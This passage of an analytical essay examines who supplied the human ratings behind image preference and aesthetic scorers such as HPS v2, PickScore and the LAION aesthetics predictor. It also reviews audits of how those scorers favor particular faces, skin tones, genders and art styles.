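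Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models the same year with Diffusion-DPO, which trains directly on Pick-a-Pic's choices. They were unusually frank about the raters, warning that the method can learn and spread labelers' biases and that a diverse, representative set of labelers is essential. Two later reinforcement-learning methods use preference models as rewards. Flow-GRPO (2025) uses PickScore for a task it calls human preference alignment, and DanceGRPO (2025) uses a version of HPS v2 as a measure of image aesthetics. "Image aesthetics" leaves out part of what the HPS v2 contractors judged, since their guide also covered how well the image matched the prompt.

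Papers on newer methods often describe their datasets in an appendix. *BalancedDPO* (2025) and *FestDPO* (2026) both say there that Pick-a-Pic's choices came from users of a web application. For HPD v2, they give the number of choices and images but no information about the contractors. This is probably because Kirstain and colleagues mention Pick-a-Pic's users in their abstract, while the abstract of the HPD v2 paper gives only the counts.

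### Following HPS v2 from the contractor to the method paper

HPS v2 is a good score to trace, because its creators published more about their raters than most. Information drops out at each step.

1. **Ranking.** A contractor ranks four images made from the same prompt. At this point the researchers know who is judging, what the guide says and how the person did on the entrance test.
2. **Dataset.** The researchers split each ranking into six pairwise choices, so 107,515 rankings become 645,090 training choices. They don't record which contractor made which choice. The older Discord dataset kept an anonymous identifier for each user, so in this respect the newer dataset, whose creators present it as more transparent, contains less information.
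3. **Scorer.** The researchers adjust CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text, until it predicts the choices. It now gives any image a single number. They describe that number as reflecting "humans' average preferences", although the average covers at most 57 people and counts those who ranked more images more heavily.
4. **Method paper.** Another team uses the scorer or its test data and describes them in a few lines. The table of contractors, the ranking guide and the warning about bias remain in the original paper.

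Copying can also introduce errors. The abstract of the HPD v2 paper refers to "433,760 pairs of images", but the paper's datasheet confirms that 433,760 is the number of individual images. *BalancedDPO* and *FestDPO* both repeat the mistake, though *FestDPO* rounds the number. The mistake is harmless for their algorithms, but it suggests that researchers copy descriptions of data from abstracts into appendices without checking the datasheet.

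*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) makes a more serious error in an appendix, where it describes HPS v2 as having 25,205 human annotations from the Stable Foundation Discord community. Those figures belong to the first HPD dataset. A reader would picture thousands of hobbyists choosing among their own images, but the people behind HPS v2 were a few dozen contractors who followed written rules to rank images generated from other people's prompts.

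HPSv3 makes tracing harder still, because its 1.52 million training pairs come from several pools of raters.

| Source | Training pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HPD v3 annotators | 652,000 | 43% |
| Pick-a-Pic users | 350,000 | 23% |
| HPD v2 contractors | 250,000 | 16% |
| Midjourney users | 150,000 | 10% |
| ImageReward annotators | 120,000 | 8% |

Ma and colleagues chose the HPD v2 pairs with a filtering model trained on examples they selected by hand. A researcher who reports an improvement in "HPSv3 score" is therefore reporting an improvement on a blend of volunteers' personal taste, contractors' rankings and verdicts checked against professional artists. Nobody set the proportions by considering how much each group's taste should count.

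### The scorer as a test bed

The best defense of researchers who don't describe the raters, in image generation as in language modeling, is that they use a scorer to test an algorithm, so it doesn't matter whose taste the scorer reflects. Black and colleagues also trained models to produce images that compress into smaller or larger files, which requires no human ratings.

*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) presents a method for learning what an individual user likes in images. For one set of experiments, the researchers kept Pick-a-Pic's image pairs but replaced the human choices with ones generated from a formula whose weights they knew. The outcome therefore didn't depend on anyone's taste, and they could check whether the method recovered the right weights. Each repetition used 100 pairs for fitting and 100 for evaluation.

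To test whether the method predicts real people's choices, the researchers took the 631 users with the most recorded comparisons, learned a separate reward for each, and tested it on 50 choices they had held back. They could do this because Pick-a-Pic identifies its users by anonymous codes. Most researchers who develop preference-optimization methods treat the same data as the judgment of a single group. The 631 users were unusually active, so the results may not apply to people who tried the application only once or twice.

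As with language models, the defense doesn't cover broader claims. For example, *Towards General Preference Alignment* introduces the HPS v2 test set as a way to evaluate how well its models "reflect human preferences". The paper could avoid the problem with almost no extra effort by reporting the result as a gain in HPS v2 and describing HPS v2's 57 contractors in a sentence.

### A developer that built its own scorer

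Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an openly available image generator and the aesthetic scorer behind it, ERNIE-Image-Aes. Because Baidu was releasing a finished generator, it couldn't treat the scorer purely as a test bed. It built its own because it found systematic biases in existing scorers, including the LAION scorer's tendency to overrate AI-generated images.

The raters' taste affected what the generator learned before any preference optimization took place. Baidu used the scorer to rate all the images in its initial training collection, then showed the generator high-scoring images more often and gave more weight to categories with higher average scores.

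Annotators compared two images at a time and were reminded that the only criterion was "which one do you think looks more aesthetically pleasing?" Baidu organized the comparisons like a Swiss-system chess tournament, in which each round pairs images with similar results so far. This produces a reliable ranking with fewer comparisons than comparing every possible pair. At first several annotators shared a tournament, but the results were inconsistent. Baidu attributed this to interference between the annotators' implicit standards, so it gave each annotator a separate tournament and combined the labels afterward. This made each person's ranking coherent, but the combined labels still come from people with different standards.

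Baidu first required every annotator to pass an aesthetic calibration test because, it explains, aesthetic sensitivity varies considerably between people and training alone can't reliably improve it. This treats aesthetic judgment as a skill that some people lack, which makes the annotators closer to experts than to a sample of the public. The explanation leaves out whose answers counted as correct, so readers can't tell whose taste the test selected for.

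Baidu gives the most detail about the people who labeled ERIA-1K, a set of 1,000 images for evaluating aesthetic scorers. They had professional backgrounds in fine arts, design and photography, from institutions including the Central Academy of Fine Arts and the Communication University of China. The new scorer's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74 with theirs (1 would mean an identical order), compared with 0.45 for the best existing scorer. But these annotators had passed the same kind of calibration test and followed the same tournament procedure as the people who supplied the scorer's training labels. The result therefore shows that the scorer learned Baidu's standard well, but not whether people outside this group would rank the images the same way.

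The backgrounds apply only to the annotators of ERIA-1K, which Baidu used to test the scorer. Baidu describes the scorer's training data as "internally annotated", without saying whether art professionals did the work. It also trained the generator directly on human choices, using DPO to match "human aesthetic preferences". It calls this data high-quality and human-annotated, but its description of that step doesn't identify the annotators.

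## Who rated the images behind the LAION aesthetics predictor

The LAION scorer that Baidu chose to replace is one of the most widely used aesthetic predictors. LAION is a German nonprofit that publishes open datasets for AI research. Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher, founded it in 2021. Its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, links to more than five billion captioned web images, and Schuhmann built the predictor to find the attractive ones.

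*LAION-AESTHETICS* (Schuhmann, 2022) reports that, of 2.37 billion images with English captions, about 1.2 billion scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, 12 million at least 6 and 625,000 at least 6.5. The team behind Stable Diffusion trained the model's first version on the images that scored at least 5. Other researchers have used the predictor to filter their own datasets, to judge generated images and, in DDPO, to provide the reward. The raters' taste can therefore influence a generator both through the images it learns from and through the score it learns to maximize.

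### Three groups of raters

Taylor and colleagues reconstructed the predictor's history from public documents, code repositories and a video. They found that Schuhmann had combined three datasets of images rated from 1 to 10.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2012 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Share of training images | 60% | 34% | 6% |
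| Type of image | Contest photographs | AI-generated images | Images from LAION-5B, collected for their logos |
| Raters | Voters on dpchallenge.com | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
| Average ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Documentation | Conference paper | README file | One sentence |

Taylor and colleagues infer that most of AVA's contest voters were western, because the site was in English and less than a third of the world's population was online at the time. *Models All The Way Down*, by Buschek and Thorp, offers more direct evidence from the top 50 reviewers on the site's activity leaderboard, who had written more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe, and most of the group were middle-aged photography enthusiasts from small American cities. However, the leaderboard was years newer than AVA, and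 the most active reviewers may differ from ordinary voters.

John David Pressman, then a researcher at Stability AI, collected the Simulacra ratings with a bot on Discord. Volunteers typed prompts, and the bot returned generated images for them to rate. Biderman reports in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* that the full dataset has more than 238,000 images and 176,000 ratings, and that all the users agreed to put their work in the public domain. Many of the images evidently have no rating. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings, or roughly 3,000 each on average.

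Schuhmann added LAION-Logos to improve the predictor's scores for images containing text. His announcement links to the other two datasets but not to this one, so Taylor and colleagues searched LAION's Discord server and found an unlisted YouTube video in which Schuhmann mentions where the dataset is stored. They counted 26,730 images, whereas the announcement gives 15,000. The raters were 18 LAION volunteers, and nothing else is known about them.

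If the 50 most active Simulacra volunteers spread their ratings evenly over the images, they and the 18 logo raters supplied more than a third of the scores used to train the predictor.

### Pressman's warning

Pressman acknowledged that the people who rated the Simulacra images were a narrow group. In the dataset's README, which Taylor and colleagues quote, he describes them as largely "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and says their preferences "are not universal among humanity". He assumed, without surveying them, that most lived in the United States or Europe. Because many were open-source AI developers and enthusiasts, he expected their ratings to lean "STEM, fantasy, nerdy, esoteric". Buschek and Thorp also quote him as saying that a "handful of users" gave most of the ratings and their "aesthetic preferences dominate the dataset".

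Pressman, who goes by JD-P on the site, is less careful in his other README, *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions Bot*, which covers the bot's code. He says the purpose is to make generated images better at "satisfying human preferences", but doesn't say which humans.

Researchers who used the predictor could easily have found Pressman's warning. Caldas Vianna (2023) cited it within about a year, in *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, and asked whose taste the data contained. Schuhmann's announcement gives the sizes of the datasets but includes almost nothing about the raters. It also lists 176,000 Simulacra ratings, which is probably the source of the DDPO paper's figure for the whole predictor. If so, that figure leaves out the contest photographs, which make up most of the training images. Readers can check whether later papers that use the predictor repeat Pressman's warning.

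### Different judgments on one scale

Schuhmann writes that the predictor estimates how much people would say they like an image, on a scale from 1 to 10. That describes the Simulacra and logo ratings, but voters on dpchallenge.com were judging entries in themed contests. A photograph's score in a skyscape contest reflects how it compares with other skyscapes, so scores from different contests aren't directly comparable. Murray and colleagues found that entries in contests with unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores.

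Suppose the winner of a contest about fear averages 6, and so does a mediocre entry in a contest about sunsets. The predictor is trained to give both images a 6. It can also learn to give frightening images low scores in general, even though the voters may have thought the winner was an excellent photograph of its kind. Subtracting each contest's average from its scores would reduce this problem, but the adjusted scores would be harder to combine with ratings that don't come from contests.

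The Simulacra volunteers may have judged images by a different standard than the contest voters did. In 2022 image generators often produced distorted faces and hands, so a volunteer might have given a 7 to any portrait that came out well. A contest voter who gave a photograph a 7 was comparing it with the work of other keen photographers. If the volunteers were more generous, the predictor would overrate AI-generated images, which is the bias Baidu reports. To find out, researchers would need both groups to rate the same images.

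Combining the datasets also changes how much each person's opinion counts. AVA has about 54 million votes, more than 99% of the total, but Schuhmann reduced them to one average per photograph. Most Simulacra images have one rating, which becomes the target. As a result, a typical Simulacra rating has about 175 times as much influence as an AVA vote.

A single rating is much less reliable than an average of many. If people's scores for an image have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of 210 votes has a standard error of about 0.1, while a single rating has one of 1.5. Fitting a model to many images averages out some of this random error, but it can't remove a preference that the most active volunteers share.

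Averaging the ratings discards the disagreement that Murray and colleagues had been careful to publish. Most Simulacra and logo images had only one rater each, so there is no disagreement to discard. The predictor trained on AVA now has a problem that AVA's creators had criticized in earlier work. Taylor and colleagues point out that the creators faulted earlier researchers for taking numerical scores for granted, which made it "difficult to understand what the aesthetic classifiers really model".

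### The developer's own taste

Schuhmann tried several types of model, all of which took as input the features that OpenAI's CLIP model extracts from an image. He chose a simple linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some of the more complex models predicted the raters' scores slightly better, but the linear model produced "in our subjective view the visually most appealing results" when ranking images from LAION-5B.

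He also decided how to combine the datasets by looking at the results. In the video, he says that according to his "subjective taste" it was best to include each dataset once. This gave every image about the same weight, so the photographs had the most influence.

In Coyne's terms, the announcement presents the ratings as evidence of what people like, but Schuhmann made the final choices by his own judgment, as a developer would under extension. He didn't hide this, so it isn't misattribution. Looking at the rankings also made technical sense, because the model with the lowest error on contest photographs and generated images isn't necessarily the best at ranking product photos and diagrams from web pages, and he had no ratings for those.

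Taylor and colleagues go further and say that the predictor was designed to the taste of "one particular white, western, man". Schuhmann did choose between candidate models by his own taste, but all of them were trained on the same ratings, and he describes the differences in error as slight. Readers can't tell how much his choices changed the scores of particular kinds of images. Measuring that would require comparing the rejected models with the one he released, and he says in the video that he can no longer find some of his code.

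He evidently regarded the predictor as a first attempt, since he asked for volunteers to improve it and encouraged people to try larger datasets. In *COLLABORATION BETWEEN LAION AND THE STABLE HORDE*, Thoukydidis and hlky later announced that hlky had retrained it with a different version of CLIP, but on the same three datasets, which they call limited. They planned to collect new ratings from the Stable Horde, another community of people interested in generated images. According to Taylor and colleagues, LAION had still not released a new aesthetic model by January 2026.

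### Which web images score highly

Taylor and colleagues audited the predictor on web images and two art collections. They focused on images that scored at least 6.5, because researchers often use this cutoff to select high-quality images for training. Only about one in 3,800 of the web images with English captions meets it.

For the web images, they searched the captions for words describing groups of people. They compared images above the cutoff with the whole collection of 1.2 billion images that scored at least 4.5, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

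PMI = log( P(score ≥ 6.5 | caption contains the word) / P(score ≥ 6.5) ).

Images with the word in their caption pass the cutoff more often than average when the value is positive and less often when it is negative.

"Woman" or "women" had the highest value of any search term and appeared in 15,706 captions above the cutoff. Words for men and for LGBTQ people were underrepresented. "Gay" appeared in 102 captions above the cutoff, "lesbian" in 20, "transgender" in nine, "bisexual" in two and "non-binary" in none. Words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were overrepresented, while those for Jews and Muslims were underrepresented. Words for Asian and African people were better represented than those for Latino, Caucasian or European people.

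The last result doesn't show that the predictor favors pictures of Asian and African people over pictures of white people, because captions often leave out that someone is white, as Taylor and colleagues note. Their search for "white" would also have matched white flowers and black-and-white photographs. The captions are the alternative text that website owners attach to images, and Buschek and Thorp observe that owners often write it for search engines.

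The result for women is based on far more images, but it could have more than one cause. The 25 most common websites supplied 36% of the images that scored at least 4.5 and 52% of those that scored at least 6.5. The additional sites in the second group were mostly ones where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px. If such sites have many polished portraits of women, the word would be overrepresented even if the predictor responded only to the polish. Either way, anyone who trains a generator on the images above the cutoff gets the same imbalance.

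### Which art scores highly

Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 images, published by the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, of works from its collection, and 177 reached 6.5. The table shows ten of the museum's 19 departments.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored at least 6.5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 | 1.5% |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 | 0.4% |
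| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 | 0.2% |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 | 0.2% |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 13 | 0.02% |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 | 0.003% |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas, and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0% |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 | 0% |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 | 0% |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 | 0% |

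The 177 images included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolors and 15 photographs. Hokusai and Hiroshige, two nineteenth-century printmakers known for their landscapes, made 55 of them.

Taylor and colleagues argue that the predictor has an "imperial gaze", meaning that it scores art according to white, western taste. They think the Japanese prints fit this argument because western artists have long been fascinated by Japanese art. But they say a preference for flat, figurative pictures may partly explain the results.

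Their own figures make the second explanation look stronger. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the western tradition, had the lowest median. Only one of 37,709 images of European sculpture and decorative art passed the cutoff, and none of the medieval art or the arms and armor did. If the predictor mainly favored western culture, these departments should have done better. Like many of the non-western departments, they consist largely of three-dimensional objects. Comparing Islamic paintings with European ones would be more informative than comparing whole departments.

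None of the 6,191 images of African, ancient American and Oceanian art reached 6.5, but only one or two would have if they had reached it at the same rate as web images. About half the web images with English captions scored at least 4.5, and the median scores for African, Egyptian and Islamic art were all slightly higher than that. The predictor therefore doesn't rate a typical image from these departments below a typical web image, but it almost never gives one a top score. This distinction matters for Stable Diffusion because its developers used a much lower cutoff of 5.

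Taylor and colleagues used WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of visual art, to compare mostly flat pictures with one another. The dataset has 81,444 works, mainly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s.

| Genre or style | Works | Median score | Scored at least 6.5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 539 | 11.7% |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 693 | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 505 | 3.8% |
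| Nude painting | 1,923 | 5.45 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0 | 0% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 634 | 5.9% |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 646 | 4.9% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 12 | 0.5% |
| Abstract Expressionism | 2,782 | 4.96 | 0 | 0% |

Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes made up 39% of the works and 73% of those above the cutoff. The differences between artists were even larger. Edouard Cortès, who painted French street scenes, had 208 of 214 works above the cutoff, and Antoine Blanchard, who painted similar subjects, had 168 of 170. Pablo Picasso had one of 762, and Salvador Dalí and Andy Warhol had none.

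Works by Cortès and Blanchard probably account for most of the predictor's apparent preference for cityscapes. If WikiArt classes nearly all their works as cityscapes, only about 4% of the other cityscapes passed, roughly the same share as for landscapes. The evidence that the predictor favors representational pictures over abstract ones is much stronger, because that pattern holds across thousands of works in several styles.

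Taylor and colleagues also see a heterosexual male gaze in the predictor, mainly because of the captions that mention women. The WikiArt results fit this less well, because such a gaze would presumably favor nudes, and only three of 1,923 nudes passed the cutoff.

### From the raters to the scores

Taylor and colleagues say the predictor may score realistic pictures highly because most of its training data is photographs, and western art highly because most of the raters were western. They suggest that it is better described as a measure of photorealism than of aesthetic quality. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of several image scorers, calls this the earlier finding closest to its own.

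A taste for photorealism explains why abstract art scores badly, but it fits the other results less well. Photographs are the most photorealistic works in the museum, yet European paintings had a higher median score and passed the cutoff about seven times as often. Faded prints and old portraits among the photographs might account for some of that gap. Impressionist paintings scored about as well as realist ones, and woodblock prints, with their outlines and flat areas of color, made up a third of the museum's top-scoring images. A taste for picturesque, easily recognizable scenes would explain these results better.

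Baidu's researchers compared several predictors on a small set of images and report that LAION's gave disproportionately high scores to an anime picture and two casual snapshots. A pure preference for realism would not easily explain the anime picture's score. The snapshots are realistic, but contest photographers would be unlikely to admire them. But three images that Baidu chose to illustrate biases are weak evidence of a general pattern.

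Baidu has stronger evidence that its annotators disagree with the predictor. On ERIA-1K, the predictor's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the ratings of Baidu's art-trained annotators. This could mean that the predictor is inaccurate or that the people who rated its training images had different taste. Baidu attributes the predictor's bias toward anime and snapshots to training data from communities that make AI-generated images. That could be true of the Simulacra ratings, but Baidu overlooks the contest photographs, which make up 60% of the training images.

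The scores also don't fully match the raters' tastes. Pressman expected his volunteers to favor fantasy and the esoteric, yet none of Dalí's 479 works reached 6.5. The contest photographs may have influenced the scores more than the volunteers' taste did, or the volunteers may have preferred fantasy and science fiction to surrealism.

A more basic problem is that the raters never judged most of the kinds of art in the audit. They scored contest photographs, generated images and logos, and the predictor extrapolated from these to Egyptian statues and Islamic ceramics. Its low scores therefore don't show that the raters disliked such art. A predictor trained on Egyptian photographers' votes on the same contest entries might have given Egyptian statues equally low scores. The museum's photography matters too, because the predictor scores a picture of a statue, including the background and lighting.

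CLIP is another possible source of the patterns. The predictor has no information about an image except its CLIP features, and OpenAI has not disclosed CLIP's training data. If CLIP represents some kinds of art poorly, a linear model can't recover the missing detail, whoever supplied the ratings.

Researchers could separate these influences by changing one at a time. They could ask people from other countries to rate the same training images, fit the same linear model to the new ratings and run the museum audit again. If more Egyptian and Islamic art then scored highly, the original raters' taste would be at least partly responsible. If the results barely changed, the choice of training images or CLIP would be a likelier cause. Researchers can already test CLIP's influence with the predictor that Thoukydidis and hlky describe, because hlky kept the original ratings and changed only the version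 of CLIP.

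## Whether image reward models carry their raters' tastes

A scorer can have a bias that its raters never had. Suppose an image scorer gives attractive faces higher scores than plain ones. There are at least four possible reasons:

- The raters liked attractive faces, and other people would have liked them less.
- The instructions asked about aesthetic appeal, and the same people would have chosen differently if asked about image quality.
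- The images were lopsided. If the generators drew attractive faces with fewer flaws, perhaps because they had learned from photographs of celebrities, raters who cared only about flaws would still have picked them.
- The pretrained model already connected attractive faces with good pictures. Researchers built PickScore and HPS v2 by adjusting CLIP, which had learned from captioned images before it learned from any rater.

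Replacing the raters would remove an image scorer's bias only if their taste had caused it. Several research teams have found biases in image scorers, but most of their experiments change more than one possible cause at a time.

### Asking about quality or about taste

Mannering and colleagues tested the effect of instructions directly. They recruited 51 people through Prolific and analyzed the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference". The researchers let participants believe that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs of celebrities. Participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

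The main test used only the two real photographs in each set, since neither could contain a generator's mistakes. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive above the other under both instructions, but the tendency was stronger in the group that ranked by aesthetic preference (p = 0.028). Both groups came from the same website and ranked faces from the same stock of 400 images, so this is the most direct evidence that instructions affect what a preference dataset records, regardless of who the raters are.

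The evidence is not strong, though. The researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual cutoff. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have called a face attractive because they had just ranked it highly. The paper doesn't describe the participants' backgrounds, so it can't show whether attractiveness matters more to some groups of raters than to others.

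Mannering and colleagues then simulated the kind of leaderboard where people vote between two models' images and the votes determine each model's Elo rating. They used their participants' rankings as votes in contests between real and generated faces.

| Contest | Fidelity instruction | Aesthetic instruction | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attractive generated faces against less attractive real ones | Generated faces lead by 117 points | Generated faces lead by 131 | Generated faces lead by 124 |
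| More attractive real faces against less attractive generated ones | Generated faces lead by 3 | Real faces lead by 24 | Real faces lead by 12 |

A lead of 124 points corresponds to winning about 67% of votes. In the first contest, the average attractiveness ratings differed by 34 points out of 100, and changing the wording of the instruction barely changed the generated faces' expected share of votes, which was 66% under one wording and 68% under the other. In the second contest, the ratings differed by only 10 points, and the wording determined which side was expected to win more votes. Because the researchers chose the faces by their participants' own attractiveness ratings, the simulation shows how attractiveness could distort a leaderboard but doesn't measure distortion in any existing one.

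### From rankings to scorers

To look for the same tendency in trained reward models, Mannering and colleagues took 100 celebrity portraits and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, one at a time. They scored each of the resulting 16,000 images against the caption "a photo of a face".

| Scorer | Correlation between score and edited attractiveness |
|---|---|
| HPS v2.1 | 0.68 |
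| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS, another image preference model | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |
| LAION predictor | No more than 0.31 |
| CLIP | No more than 0.27 |

The paper lists only the five attributes most strongly correlated with each score. Attractiveness isn't among them for the LAION predictor or CLIP, so the table gives upper limits for those two. For the first four scorers, attractiveness was the most strongly correlated of all 40 attributes. HPSv3's scores also correlated at 0.35 with attractiveness in each of two collections of unedited photographs, so flaws introduced by the editing can't explain the whole effect.

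Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward's correlation is lower because its instructions put less weight on personal taste. That fits their user study, but comparing ImageReward with PickScore can't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the two also differ in their raters, images and pretrained models (ImageReward started from BLIP). ImageReward's annotators also described and rated each image before ranking, which may have made them look more carefully. Its correlation also depended on the captions, and disappeared when a language model wrote a separate one for each image.

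The researchers included CLIP and the LAION predictor as controls, describing both as not trained on human preference data. This is true of CLIP, but Schuhmann fitted the LAION predictor to people's ratings. The comparison with CLIP still supports their argument. PickScore and the HPS v2 scorers began as versions of CLIP, so something about training on preferences probably strengthened the link with attractiveness. The LAION predictor, trained mostly on scores from themed photography contests, is evidence that human ratings don't automatically create a strong link.

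### Optimizing images against a reward

A small bias in a score may have a large effect once a developer starts maximizing that score. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied this with ReNO, a method that leaves the image generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise from which it builds a picture. They repeated the following step 100 times:

new noise = old noise + η · ∇[ K(noise) + λ · R(image, prompt) ].

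R is the reward, λ is its weight, and K is a term that keeps the noise realistic. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which the bracketed quantity rises fastest, and η sets the step size.

In one experiment, researchers prompted image generators for full-body photos of men and women, many doing everyday things such as riding a bike. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. No other reward had as large an effect overall, which suggests that the generators were not the only cause.

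The tastes of Pick-a-Pic's users are an obvious possible explanation for what PickScore rewards, but the users wrote the prompts as well as choosing between the images. An earlier study that Abdel Magid and colleagues cite found child sexual abuse material in the dataset, so the application's ban on sexual content evidently didn't keep it all out. PickScore may have learned from what users requested, from what they picked, or from both.

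In an experiment on race, the researchers searched for starting noise that made an image generator draw, for example, a Black female doctor when the prompt mentioned only a doctor. They then optimized the noise separately to increase each reward. They classified the people in the images by comparing the images' CLIP features with those of photographs of people who had reported their own race. Of the images initially classified as non-White, 89.2% were classified as White after optimization with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP.

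The generators probably account for some of this. They usually draw White people when a prompt doesn't mention race, and the researchers had searched for unusual noise that produced someone else. Any large change to that noise could return the picture to the generator's default. CLIP's 36.2% also shows that the change can happen with a reward that never learned from raters. But subtracting it from the HPS figure wouldn't give the raters' share. The researchers weighted HPS at 5 and CLIP at 0.01, and the two scores have different scales, so the noise may have moved further in one case.

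The reward models evidently contributed too. When Abdel Magid and colleagues minimized the reward instead of maximizing it, non-White subjects mostly stayed non-White, and with HPS and ImageReward more people from other groups became Black. If the generators' default had been the only cause, minimizing the reward should also have made more people White.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of generated images that differed mainly in a person's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest and Asian subjects lowest, even when the caption was unflattering, such as one calling the person dishonest. Raters' preference for people like themselves doesn't easily explain this, because the documentation for both scorers suggests that the annotators were Chinese. The raters may have favored White faces anyway, or the older generators may have drawn White faces with fewer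 flaws. The researchers list the images, the raters and the design of the models as possible sources of bias, but don't try to separate their effects.

Mannering and colleagues also used ReNO, with HPS v2.1 as the reward. When they asked for "a photo of an unattractive face", one generator's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a predicted attractiveness scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller test with 300 face images, 61 men became women and three women became men. Abdel Magid and colleagues found the opposite shift with ImageReward, which turned more than 39% of the women in their images into men. The prompts differed, but the opposite results make it unlikely that the generators' defaults fully explain the shifts.

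Optimization can also produce images that score higher but that people like less. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite prompts to raise an image's HPSv3 score. When people compared the results with images from the original prompts, the optimized images rated 57 Elo points lower, which corresponds to winning about 42% of the time. A strange feature of an optimized image may therefore reflect an error in the scorer that the optimization exploited, rather than the taste of HPSv3's raters or anyone else.

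### Altering one photograph at a time

Besides race, images of different people differ in hair, clothing, lighting and background, all of which may affect the score. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Mingyang Xu avoids this problem by comparing each photograph only with altered copies of itself. Xu lightened and darkened the skin in 210 real photographs of faces, by three amounts in each direction, and left everything else unchanged.

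Plotting the score against the change in lightness gives a dose-response curve. The curve would rise as the skin gets lighter if a scorer gave lighter skin higher scores, and would peak at the original photograph if it penalized any alteration. The curves for the LAION predictor and PickScore peaked at the original. Xu then applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin. The average penalty was 0.81 times as large as the penalty for changing the skin with the LAION predictor and 1.22 times as large with PickScore, and neither difference was statistically significant. These scorers evidently responded more to the alteration of the photograph than to skin color.

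The paper's title is broader than its results. The peak was not significant for ImageReward, and HPS v2 gave slightly higher scores to altered photographs than to the originals. PickScore also gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs, which doesn't fit a preference for fidelity.

HPS v2 favored lighter over darker versions of the same real face by 0.0022. Xu calls HPS v2's responses negligible because they were about 90 times smaller than the LAION predictor's, but that comparison is misleading, since the LAION predictor uses a scale from 1 to 10 and HPS v2's scores vary much less. In Mannering and colleagues' tests, the standard deviation of HPS v2.1 scores for generated faces was only about 0.01 to 0.02, so a difference of 0.0022 is small but not obviously negligible. When Xu simulated choosing the highest-scoring of four versions, HPS v2 also shifted the choice toward lighter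 skin. This is consistent with Abdel Magid and colleagues' finding that HPS ranks White subjects highest.

Comparing edited versions of one photograph can also give a different result from comparing photographs of different people, and both results can be correct. If photographs of two people score 6.0 and 5.5, and making either person's skin lighter or darker lowers the score by 0.1, Xu's method would show no preference for lighter or darker skin, but comparing the two people would show a gap of half a point. Changing the lightness of someone's skin doesn't change their features or hair, so it can't show how a scorer rates people of different races. Xu acknowledges this and says the audit neither confirms nor refutes Abdel Magid and colleagues' results.

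The audit gives a reason to be careful with results from generated images. On 54 generated faces, the LAION predictor gave higher scores to darker skin. Picking the highest-scoring of four versions shifted skin tone by 26 degrees on a dermatological scale, roughly one step on the standard six-step classification of skin types. On real photographs, the shift was 0.2 degrees and not significant. The image generator had apparently changed other things along with skin color. Abdel Magid and colleagues' matched images also came from generators, and Mannering and colleagues' edits may also have changed more than the intended attribute.

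Xu tests finished scorers, so the audit can't show whether a scorer's penalties came from its raters. PickScore may penalize altered skin because its users disliked unnatural images, or because the alteration makes a photograph less like what CLIP learned to recognize.

### Changing only the labels

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced gender bias from preference data through scorers to video generators. They began with human choices between an image of a man and an image of a woman performing the same action. In HPD v2, raters favored men for 18 of 26 actions. In Pick-a-Pic, they favored women for 11 of 18. The Pick-a-Pic result is weak evidence of a preference, since 18 coin tosses produce at least 11 heads about 24% of the time. The HPD v2 result is stronger evidence, since the chance of at least 18 heads in 26 tosses is about 4%.

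The researchers next used one generator to make images of men and women from seven ethnic groups performing 42 activities, and scored the images against a prompt that didn't mention gender. They also trained a video model using the reward models' scores, then counted the men and women in its videos. Before this training, about 90% of the people in the videos were men.

| Scorer | Men's average score minus women's, in standard deviations | Men's share of videos after training |
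|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | Not tested |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
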